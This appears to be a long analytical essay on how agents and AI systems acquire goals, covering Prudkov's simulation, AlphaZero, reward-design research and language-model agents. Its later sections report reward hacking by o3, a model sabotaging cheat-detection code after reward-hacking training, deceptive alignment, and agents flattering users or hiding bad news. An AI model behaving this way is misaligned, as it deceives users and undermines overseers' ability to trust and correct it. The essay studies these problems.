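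The agent usually perceives five or six objects at once. They pull it in different directions, so it often gets stuck repeating the same movements in a small area. Prudkov compares it to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical story that starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay.

A neural network controls the agent. Signals pass from its receptors to a layer of "goal neurons" and then to motor neurons, which move it. Prudkov ran the network in four modes:

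- In Mode 1, the network never changes.
- In Mode 2, its connections change only when the agent touches a red or green object.
- In Mode 3, they also change when the activity of the goal neurons changes.
- In Mode 4, the network can also grow new goal neurons.

The program measures changes in activity by averaging the squared difference between each goal neuron's present and previous output. In Mode 4, it does nothing if the result is below 0.01, adjusts connections if it is between 0.01 and 0.05, and adds neurons if it is higher. For example, if every goal neuron's output changed by 0.2, the result would be 0.04, and the program would adjust connections. A change of 0.3 would give 0.09, and the program would add neurons.

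To make a new neuron, the program finds the two goal neurons whose outputs have changed least. It copies about 70% of the new neuron's incoming connections from one of them and the rest from the other. It also copies about 70% of the outgoing connections from that same first neuron and connects the rest to motor neurons chosen at random. It repeats this until a coherence score reaches a threshold.

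Prudkov ran each mode 50 times for 15 minutes. The agent touched these numbers of objects on average:

| Mode | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.65 | 4.53 | 4.05 | 5.02 | 18.24 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.74 | 2.80 | 10.02 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 2.90 | 3.22 | 2.38 | 10.44 |
| 4 | 13.74 | 15.72 | 16.12 | 15.78 | 61.36 |

The agent touched about 31% of the objects in Mode 4 and 9% in Mode 1. The difference between Modes 3 and 4 is far too large to be due to chance. Ordinary learning didn't help the agent escape, since it touched fewer objects in Modes 2 and 3 than when it learned nothing. Prudkov concludes that joint construction gets the agent out of traps better.

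But the number of objects touched measures how much the agent moves around, and nobody gave it the goal of touching objects. Mode 4 also did worse in one respect. The agent touched about seven times as many red objects as in Modes 2 and 3, although touching them is supposed to teach it to avoid them.

The agent might also move more in Mode 4 for reasons unrelated to goals. Some of the new connections are random, and randomness can free an agent that is stuck. The new neurons also send signals to the motor neurons. Each motor neuron starts with connections from five goal neurons, and that number stays the same in Modes 1 to 3. In Mode 4, it can increase as the network grows from 28 goal neurons to as many as 2,000, so the motor neurons may receive much stronger signals and move the agent further at each step. Prudkov found that the number of goal neurons had little effect if it stayed constant,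 but that doesn't rule out an effect of the added connections.

The coherence score starts at zero and rises every time the program copies an incoming connection, whatever the neurons are doing, so it doesn't measure how well they work together. To show that joint construction caused the result, Prudkov would need to compare Mode 4 with a network that grows at the same rate but with entirely random connections.

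The simulation also compares Mode 4 only with three versions of the same agent that are bad at escaping traps, not with agents designed to explore or plan. Prudkov considers rewarding the agent for leaving a trap, but points out that someone would then have to define a trap. An agent that turned in a random direction every few seconds would need no such definition, and might touch many objects too.

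Prudkov accepts that wandering round the field doesn't look goal-directed, so he bases his claim that the agent forms goals on a different result. When the agent had been stuck in one area for a long time, he moved it somewhere else by hand. In Modes 1 to 3, it then moved chaotically until it got stuck again, but in Mode 4 it sometimes went quickly back to its old position. This happened in about 10% of runs that had lasted more than ten minutes and whose network had more than 1,500 goal neurons. If he switched the agent to another mode but changed nothing else, it no longer returned. He concludes that the agent had adopted the goal of staying where it was, and that the growth of new neurons gave it the means to get back.

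A return rate of 10% means little without knowing how often an agent that moves around a lot would return to the same area by chance. The effect of switching modes isn't strong evidence either, because an agent in Modes 1 to 3 soon gets stuck and would rarely complete the journey even if it had a goal.

In *GOALIATH*, the psychologist Bernhard Hommel (2022) warns that observers readily see goals that may not exist. In a 1944 experiment, people watched a film of moving geometric shapes and made up stories about what the shapes wanted. Valentino Braitenberg later imagined simple vehicles, with a few parts connected so that they moved in response to things like light, and argued that people would think the vehicles had goals and preferences. Prudkov could test whether his agent is more like Romeo than like such a vehicle by putting a wall across its way back and seeing whether it goes round.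 He calls the model purely illustrative, but it does show that a network can change its own structure without a programmer telling it what to achieve.

### Whether minimal cost is a built-in criterion

Prudkov says such an agent has no basic goals. But if humans follow a rule of minimal construction cost, they were presumably born with it, so he may seem to have replaced many innate goals with one.

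The rule about construction cost isn't quite a built-in criterion, because such a criterion scores outcomes, while construction cost applies to structures inside the agent, whatever they lead to. *Where do goals come from?* similarly distinguishes general improvement, such as getting more reward, from a goal in the narrow sense, which is a particular result. A person could therefore follow the rule from birth without being born wanting anything.

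But a rule that ignores outcomes can't explain why a hungry woman thinks of food. Nothing in the formula refers to food, and she could probably form the goal of humming a tune more easily than the goal of going shopping. For the rule to work, hunger would have to make plans about food easier to construct, or other plans harder, and it would then be influencing her goals much as it does in the innate-goal model. The pneumonia example raises a similar problem. Withholding penicillin takes no more thought than giving it, so the effort of constructing a plan can't be why the sibling wants the sister to live.

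Prudkov's design for a general AI includes an innate component for reward and punishment, which he compares to an infant's pleasure and pain. It gives the agent feedback and helps form goals, though he says it doesn't generally determine behaviour. This is reasonable, but it makes his view less distinctive, because Carruthers also thinks that people have innate motives and can acquire values those motives don't specify. Prudkov's addition is the rule of minimal cost, but we can't use it to predict what anyone will want without knowing how much reward changes the cost.

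### Whether minimising cost is a search

There are far too many possible structures for an agent to find the most efficient one by comparing them all. In Mode 4, the agent starts with 28 goal neurons. Each could send a connection to any of the other 27, which makes 28 × 27 = 756 possible connections. Each connection can be present or absent, so there are 2⁷⁵⁶, or more than 10²²⁷, ways to connect the neurons, even ignoring connection strengths. By comparison, Shannon estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ possible chess games. If joint construction worked by comparing structures, it would make the combinatorial explosion worse.

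Prudkov's comparison with physics suggests that a brain might settle into a state that requires few resources without comparing alternatives. A thrown ball follows one path without trying others first, and a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl without measuring the height of every point. Interactions among neighbouring neurons might bring the brain to such a state in the same way.

However, a marble on bumpy ground stops in the first dip that holds it, which may not be the lowest. A brain that worked like this would form a structure that is fairly easy to build rather than the easiest, and the result would depend on where it started. Prudkov can accept this, because he only wants the process to produce some action. As a shortcut, his program looks for the two goal neurons with the steadiest outputs, which requires checking at most about 2,000 numbers, and never compares whole structures.

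But heuristic search avoids the explosion in much the same way, by ignoring nearly all the possibilities. Both theories then have to explain why the few that remain are so often useful. Defenders of search can point to patterns that chess masters have learned and to dinners that turned out well before. In the marble's case, whatever shaped the ground would explain it. For a brain, that probably means evolution and past rewards, since a rule based only on internal cost would not favour plans that work.

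### Dewey's ends-in-view and Hommel's selection criteria

Much earlier, the American philosopher John Dewey had argued that ends and means shape each other. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he wrote that people are already active and form ends as they notice where their activity is leading, rather than needing a fixed end before they act. In his example, people were already throwing and shooting, and they set up targets to make the activity more meaningful.

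In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey used Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners touch the pigs, burn their fingers, lick them and like the taste. After that, they burn down a house whenever they want roast pork. The story is absurd because they value the pork without considering what they destroy to get it. Once they consider this, they should stop wanting roast pork obtained that way and may start to want an oven.

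For Dewey, people revise their ends over time as they learn about the means, and they can do it thoughtfully or badly. Prudkov holds that goals and means are constructed together instantly, unconsciously and beyond anyone's control. Much of the evidence that seems to favour Prudkov, such as Simon's architect and the bedroom games, supports Dewey's more modest claim equally well, since an agent that searched for means and sometimes changed its goal because of what it found would behave the same way.

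Hommel proposes a more detailed mechanism, in which people remember actions together with their effects, in what he calls event files. In his account, a goal is a set of criteria for selecting among these files, rather than a picture of one desired state. The criteria activate every file that matches at least one of them, the active files compete, and the one that matches best wins. The criteria can come from biological drives, from acquired needs such as achievement or power, or from an instruction someone received a minute ago.

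Suppose the hungry woman wants food (which counts for 5), a short trip (3) and low prices (2), again with invented numbers. The corner shop offers food and a short trip and scores 8, while the supermarket offers food and low prices and scores 7, so she goes to the corner shop. The day before payday, low prices might count for 4 instead of 2. The supermarket would then score 9, and she would go there without forming a new goal from scratch.

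Hommel's theory partly resembles joint construction, because each event file connects a result with a way to produce it. He bases this on evidence that people learn the effects of their movements and activate that knowledge before they act. For example, a signal on one side speeds up an action whose effect will appear on the same side. Like Prudkov, he questions dividing the mind into an automatic and a deliberate route. But in his theory the criteria exist apart from the actions, so a person can keep the criterion "reach the 35th floor" while changing from the lift to the stairs. Innate drives and arbitrary instructions can influence the same choice, and because the action is a compromise between them, Hommel doesn't expect it to be especially coherent or rational.

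The theory most easily explains how people choose among actions whose effects they already know. It is harder to apply to the parent whose child has an undiagnosed illness, because perhaps none of her event files includes a cure.

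## AI trained on a fixed reward

Prudkov gave his agent no score to maximise. Most researchers who train AI by reinforcement use one, so their systems can help show how much a fixed goal can produce, and whether a system trained on a goal ends up having it.

### How AlphaZero combines a fixed goal with search

AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the game, scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its makers gave it the rules of chess, shogi or Go, but no human games to study. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes its two parts, a neural network that evaluates positions and a search through possible future moves.

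The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. Before choosing a move, the program simulates many lines of play. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far and that it hasn't yet tried often. The share of simulations that started with each move then becomes the program's improved estimate of which move is best.

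Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search begins mostly with A, discovers a strong reply to it and turns to B. After 1,000 lines, it has started with A 250 times, B 700 times and C 50 times, so B is now the favourite. When the game is over, training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

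The first term compares the network's estimate, *v*, with the actual result, *z*. If *v* was 0.2 and the program lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term compares the network's probabilities, *p*, with the search's shares, π. It is 1.10 in the example and would fall to 0.75 if the network had given the three moves 25%, 70% and 5%. The last term discourages very large values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers. After training, the network is more likely to propose B in similar positions, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

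In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program that relied on rules people had written and tuned, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining roughly one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate in *AlphaZero* that a human grandmaster searches hundreds of positions per move, AlphaZero tens of thousands and the best conventional programs tens of millions. But AlphaZero did far more calculation on each position, so these figures overstate how much work it saved.

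A searcher can learn its heuristics by training on a fixed reward. AlphaZero learned its chess heuristics from games against itself, in a training run that used about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. That was possible because every game of chess ends in a clear result and a computer can play millions of them. Someone planning a career gets only a few attempts and may wait decades for the result.

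AlphaZero also has something like habits. If someone reversed the rules so that delivering checkmate lost the game, as Shah did with tic-tac-toe, the search would score finished games correctly, but the network would still recommend moves that were good under the old rules and overrate positions that used to be winning. The program would probably play badly until it had retrained.

### The claim that reward is enough

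AlphaZero learned to protect its king and keep its pieces mobile because both help it win, although nobody rewarded it for either. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could arise like this, as ways of getting more of some reward in a complicated world.

A squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. Even a trivial reward might be enough to produce abilities this varied. An agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects would do better if it understood tides, used tools, persuaded people to help and eventually founded a pebble-collecting company.

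"Reward is enough" hypothesises that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. It also conjectures that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment would in practice become generally intelligent. Silver and colleagues think many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. If so, we can infer little about an agent's goal from its abilities, since a very capable robot rewarded for collecting pebbles and one rewarded for cleaning would both have learned to talk.

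Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that it rests on assertion instead of specific evidence. The hypothesis shares a weakness with the behaviourists' extra drives, because a theorist can find some reward that fits almost any behaviour. Silver and colleagues recognise this and make a stronger claim, that the abilities would arise from rewards nobody chose for that purpose. Researchers could test this by training agents on several simple rewards in the same rich world and checking whether they all learn to communicate. But the paper's examples, such as board games, video games and robots that grip objects, are much narrower than such a test. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation isn't enough to explain many abilities, including language, learning and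 imitation.

Combinatorial explosion is another problem for the conjecture. Suppose founding a pebble company takes 20 decisions with 10 options each, and only one sequence works. An agent choosing at random would need about 10²⁰ attempts, or some three trillion years at one attempt per second, to get any reward from the company. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee that agents can learn fast enough, but they suggest that an agent could learn to predict reward from earlier signs, as AlphaZero does with *v*, build a model of the world, or watch others. These suggestions are reasonable, but they require a good deal besides the reward.

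In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) object that safe general AI needs more than a single-number reward, and they favour rewards with several separate components. Suppose a kitchen robot has two plans. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 1 for safety, and the second scores 5 for each. The first plan has the higher total, 11 to 10, although most parents would reject any plan that scored 1 for safety. A designer could add a heavy penalty for low safety, but would have to think of it beforehand.

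A single reward signal doesn't have to mean a single motive. Silver and colleagues point out that one number can represent a weighted mixture of objectives. Humans may work similarly, if Carruthers is right that separate motives feed into a common currency of good and bad.

### Rewards that adapt to the user

Silver and Sutton, two of the four authors, later qualified the thesis. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) still mentions the argument that a single reward might produce broad intelligence. But it acknowledges that pursuing one signal doesn't, on the face of it, give people a general-purpose AI that they can steer towards whatever they want, and that agents like AlphaZero never moved from simulated games with precise rewards to open-ended problems. Language models became much more general by learning from human-written text.

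"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that imitation has limits because a system trained on human judgements can't easily discover ideas that its judges undervalue. It calls for rewards that come from consequences. A cook who approves a recipe after reading it is judging in advance, while someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is reporting a result. AlphaProof, a mathematics program, started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

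Silver and Sutton suggest that a second neural network could set the reward so that such an agent serves its user. If the user asks for help getting fitter, this network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a score. If the user then complains of exhaustion, it could give sleep more weight. The agent would learn mostly from the measurements, with occasional corrections from the user.

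In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the immediate reward can change, but the criterion for changing it, the user's feedback, is fixed. An agent might then find that the easiest way to get better feedback is to flatter the user or hide bad news. Silver and Sutton expect feedback to correct errors in the reward, but users can correct only the errors they notice.

Silver and Sutton are both still pursuing learning from experience. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Silver's new company is worth $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, aims to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience.

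### Why the best reward can differ from the designer's aim

So far, the reward has stood for what the designer wants. But a designer might get better results by rewarding something else, and evolution seems to have done this with animals. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the idea into a formal account:

*r*\* = the reward function *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

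Here *h* is everything that happens to an agent during a lifetime of learning from reward *r*, *F*(*h*) is its fitness over that lifetime, and E is the average over the environments it might be born into. To find *r*\*, the researchers let agents live and learn with one possible reward function in many environments, average their fitness, and repeat this for other reward functions. The agents learn only from *r*, so they never receive fitness as a signal unless *r* includes it.

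In a later paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one of them, and the bird can't see it without standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten, so the obvious reward is one point per worm. The best reward they found was instead:

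reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*)

*c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it last took two steps ago earns 0.989 × 0.5, or 0.49, and one it hasn't taken for 20 steps earns 0.989 × 0.95, or 0.94. Eating adds only 0.147. Someone who saw only the formula might think its designers wanted the bird to explore and cared little whether it ate worms.

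| What the bird gets rewarded for | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| Eating only, the same as fitness | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and doing things it hasn't done lately | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about worms did worst because of a fault in how it learned. It planned as if its present surroundings were all it needed to know about, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before and got stuck. When the bird also liked novelty, it kept moving despite this mistake.

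The 2009 paper includes an agent that needs both food and water. Only eating adds to its fitness, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. The best of 3,240 reward functions set the reward just 0.04 points lower when the agent was thirsty. Larger penalties kept the agent better watered but left it too little time to eat. In another experiment, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function penalized opening boxes less than leaving them shut, so the agent spent the first half opening empty boxes and was ready when the food arrived. Harlow's monkeys, which kept opening latches without a reward, may have had a similar motive.

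These experiments help to explain why people don't simply want descendants. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent who fully understood the world would do best, in evolutionary terms, by caring only about how many descendants it had, but that an agent with a short life and an imperfect understanding does better if it also cares about eating and sex.

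The researchers chose which features the rewards could use, so the experiments show that curiosity can be useful, but not that animals acquired it this way. Other researchers have since replaced the search through reward functions with simulated births and deaths. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), scarcer food led agents to evolve smaller rewards for moving.

### Whether training gives a system the designer's goal

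A trained system may not try to achieve what its reward measures, even if the reward was carefully chosen. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Evolution selected for fitness but produced people who plan for other things, often at the expense of fitness. Similarly, training selects networks that score well on the designers' criterion, but it might produce one that searches for plans using a different criterion.

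Hubinger and colleagues called the designers' criterion the base objective and the network's own objective the mesa-objective. The two could lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards. The researchers worried most about a network that understood it was in training, because it might score well so that training would not change its objective.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a much simpler mismatch in 2022. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still get past obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skills. Like the plankton that respond to light, it was following a cue that used to coincide with a benefit. It is harder to tell whether the agent had the goal of reaching the end or only a habit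 of running right.

*Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, argues that reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it. If a baby gets juice into its mouth and enjoys it, the pleasure strengthens the reactions that got it the juice, such as reaching for a cup it can see. The baby may come to want juice without forming the further goal of getting as much pleasure as possible. Turner and Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, think it is a mistake to treat reward as the thing an agent wants. They think human values grow out of many such influences on choice, each of which becomes active in particular situations.

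Turner and Pope's view that reward strengthens the processes that led to it is close to Skinner's view of the rat and the lever, except that they allow those processes to include real planning. Pope also objects to comparing AI training with evolution. Evolution selected genomes, which set up a brain's learning rules and rewards, and each brain then learned during its lifetime, whereas AI training adjusts the network directly. Pope therefore thinks a person's learning within a lifetime is the better comparison.

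In Singh and colleagues' account, evolution searches for a reward function, and the animal uses that reward to learn how to behave. People are indifferent to fitness mostly because their reward doesn't match it, and an AI designer can close that gap by rewarding the right thing. So Pope is right that this indifference isn't good evidence about what AI training will do. But people and animals also come to want things other than what rewarded them. Children who learn to like broccoli with sugar go on liking it without, and rats work for a signal of food they no longer want. These gaps between what was rewarded and what is wanted arise within a lifetime, where Pope thinks the comparison with AI training is fair, and a designer can't close them just by writing a better reward.

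Turner's argument also applies better to some systems than others. The bird in the corridors worked out which actions would earn the most reward and then took them, so reward was its target. AlphaZero's search looks for moves that lead to wins because its makers built it to do so. An agent that had only learned reactions to what it sees would have no such target unless training happened to produce one. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, says that whether an agent explicitly thinks about reward depends on how people set it up (in the discussion below Byrnes (2025), *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). He also thinks the difference may matter less than it seems, since a ruthless agent could do the same harm whether it thinks about its reward or ruthlessness just feels right to it.

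In 2025, researchers began to see this problem in language models that companies had trained with rewards for completing tasks. The evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. In some attempts, the model instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. The cheating therefore didn't come from misunderstanding the request, but it could have come from either a goal of scoring well or a habit that training had strengthened.

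*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly that a model can learn something other than what is rewarded. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating.

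The researchers then repeated the training, this time telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The reward and the cheating were the same in both cases, but the model learned to behave differently elsewhere. This fits Turner's view that what matters is which processes the reward strengthens. It makes it harder to infer a system's goals from its reward function, but suggests there are other ways to influence those goals.

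People disagree about how much of this better training can fix. Byrnes expected companies to correct o3's dishonesty soon, because a system that can learn that right answers are good can also learn that flagrant cheating is bad. Someone replied that developers would patch the behaviour in every case they tested, but the fix would fail in more extreme cases. Byrnes's own concern is future systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement, whereas present language models get most of theirs from human text.

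### Three ways to supply the motives

Designers who doubt that one task reward is enough could build in several motives, as evolution apparently did. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a version of this in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In his design, one module measures the agent's discomfort and can't be changed by learning. A second module learns to predict future discomfort. The agent uses a model of the world to imagine the results of possible actions, and picks those with the least predicted discomfort. Designers could build safety into the fixed module, much as evolution made pain unpleasant.

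Byrnes thinks the human brain works in a similar way, with a reward function that has many terms, including ones for food, pain, suffocation and being liked or admired. In his account, a prisoner who keeps a comrade's secret under torture is still acting on these rewards. Pain counts against staying silent, the admiration of others counts in favour, and the prisoner does whatever seems more motivating overall.

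Byrnes applies the same idea to interests that look useless. One eight-year-old has read a book about trains, and another has read one about dinosaurs. Each wants to talk about his own subject because he enjoys seeing the other boy get excited about a new fact. If they read different books because the library had only one copy of each, an innate wish for admiration could lead to two different hobbies. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require an innate interest in trains. But a wish for admiration could also have explained both boys choosing dinosaurs.

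Byrnes suggests giving an AI social and moral drives that resemble human ones. Programmers could adjust the strength of each drive, perhaps giving the AI less concern for status than many people have. They couldn't predict everything it would come to value, but Byrnes points out that parents can't predict this about their children either, and most of us are content to leave the future to the next generation. Another commenter objects that people have been able to undo the mistakes of earlier generations, but a very powerful AI might make mistakes nobody could undo. Byrnes agrees that this is a danger but says his idea may be the least bad option. He also admits that nobody yet understands human social instincts well enough to copy them.

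Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and their colleagues fix less in advance by building "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals and learn to reach them. Each goal has its own test of success, and the agent typically chooses what to practise by learning progress, which may also be what keeps a person interested in a subject. In a 2019 experiment, Colas and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm tasks with several cubes, and it learned to spend little time on tasks involving cubes it couldn't reach.

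An agent with a simpler form of curiosity, which rewards anything surprising, may watch random noise on a television forever because it can never predict the next image. An agent rewarded for learning progress should lose interest, since its predictions don't improve.

| Design | What the designers fix | What the agent acquires | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single task reward, as in AlphaZero | One score | Ways to raise the score | The score leaves out something the designers care about |
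| Hard-wired motives, as LeCun and Byrnes propose | Several drives and their strengths | Values that develop from the drives | The values develop in ways nobody foresaw |
| Goals the agent sets itself, as Colas and Oudeyer propose | A rule for choosing goals | The goals as well as the skills | The goals are of no use to anyone |

Prudkov would put all three designs under the innate-goal model, but we can't predict much about an agent's behavior from that classification. AlphaZero's criterion is enough to predict that it will try to win every game it plays. But we can predict hardly anything about what a robot rewarded for learning progress will be doing next year unless we also know what it can already do and what is in the room.

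The three designs can be combined, and people seem to have elements of each. The most open-ended design is difficult for engineers because users want help with their own goals. A robot that has taught itself to stack cubes has no particular reason to stack someone's plates, unless its designers also give it a way to adopt a goal that a person states in words.

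## Language-model agents and the framing of human-level AI projects

A language-model agent can adopt a goal that a person states in words, and the most capable AI systems of 2026 work this way. Companies first train the model to predict text, then to produce answers and actions that earn high rewards. They set both training objectives before anyone uses the system. The user gives it a goal later, in a typed request, and that goal may be one that nobody at the company thought of.

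### How an agent pursues a stated goal

*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example. Researchers asked agents to shorten the time it takes to train a neural network to sort small pictures into categories with 94% accuracy, using a single graphics chip.

A program called a harness connects the language model to its tools. It typically works in a cycle:

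1. The harness gives the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some text, which may include reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as running a changed version of the network.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the record, perhaps a training time or an error message.
4. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out.

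The model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on the record before it. If a change slows the network down, that result affects what the model writes next, so it can undo the change and try another. The model's own internal numbers usually stay the same throughout. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 models at a similar speed contest, with some attempts running for up to eight days.

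The cycle resembles the General Problem Solver's, since both start from a goal that someone else supplied and look for a way to reach it. But the General Problem Solver needed a programmer's table of operators, while a language model learns what to try from training, much of it on text by people who had faced similar problems. So the agent fits the search model while it works, but its designers fixed the criteria that shaped how it searches. AlphaZero combines the two models in the same way, except that its only goal is to win.

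A user doesn't have to spell out every step for an agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Such an agent has to form many goals of its own, but they should all be instrumental. If the user cancels the request, an agent that works as intended will drop these goals, as the chocolate buyer dropped the wish for the car keys.

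It is harder to say what such an agent's final goal is, or whether it has one. The goal might be to do what the user asks, or to score well by the standard used in training. The two usually lead to the same behaviour, but when o3 copied an answer from the scoring software, its behaviour fit only the second.

### Why Prudkov thinks current AI can't reach human level

Prudkov defines human-level AI as an agent that can act in the real world as flexibly and efficiently as people do. His argument that current methods won't produce one runs roughly as follows:

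1. Every existing AI system uses either the innate architecture or the search architecture.
2. Neither architecture explains how people act and think.
3. So no existing AI system works the way people do.
4. Only a system that works the way people do can perform as well as they do in the real world.
5. So no system that uses either architecture can reach human level.

Prudkov doesn't state the fourth step, but without it, the first three show only that current AI differs from people.

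The first step is also doubtful. Prudkov puts neural networks in his innate category, but that category explains little about a language-model agent, which can prepare a tax return and then work on a theorem. Such an agent takes arbitrary goals, as in the search architecture, but it has learned which means to try first, so it may avoid the combinatorial explosion.

He also objects that the world is too complex and changeable for training to match means to every possible goal in advance, and that training depends on repetition, which is easy in a game that engineers can restart a million times but impossible in real life. The first objection applies to people too, and an agent that can try things out during a task doesn't need to know everything beforehand. The second objection is stronger. Language models partly overcome it by learning from what people have written about real situations,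 but people write very little about how to do physical tasks such as picking up a wet plate.

### Keeping track of the goal and correcting mistakes

In 2025, Prudkov argued that any agent needs a simplified model of its situation and has to keep correcting it, which requires some parts of the model to stay stable while others change. People, for example, keep a long-term aim while they revise the steps towards it. In Prudkov's view, language models have no such hierarchy because they only produce each new item from the previous ones. He concluded that they can't correct their own hallucinations, the false statements they sometimes produce with apparent confidence.

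The conclusion is reasonable for a chatbot that answers from memory and has nothing to check its answer against. An agent with tools is in a better position, because the task stays in the record while plans and results change, which provides at least a simple hierarchy, and because a failed test can show it that it was wrong.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games released in March 2026, tests this ability. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the games come with no stated rules or goal, so an agent has to work out both from what happens when it acts. Leading models scored under 1% in March, while people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness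 and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

The harness makes a large difference to a model's score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it ran in OpenAI's harness instead. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from the record. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth as much output.

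These results support Prudkov's general point, since an agent that loses its record of what it was trying to do performs much worse. But they count against his claim about language models, because the models can use a stable record when they have one. He could reply that the harness supplies the stability and that he was writing about language models themselves. That is a fair reading of his words, but it means his claim doesn't apply to the systems people actually use, in which a model can pursue a goal with the harness's help.

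Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, describes another experiment in his newsletter, in which agents had to measure how a sample of unknown material conducts heat. They had a simulator, the results of one heating experiment and a budget for four more. The researchers didn't tell them that the simulator might be wrong, for example because the real sample contained a glued joint. An agent that trusted the simulator would report the wrong properties with too much confidence. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning settings. So some language-model agents can find and correct for a mistake in their initial model of the world, though most of those tested did so poorly or only with extra reasoning.

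### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into the programming language Lean and check it.

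People chose the agents' goal and changed their instructions along the way. OpenAI's researchers began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, for a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect each group's best ideas, and passed these on to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as working under mathematicians' direction.

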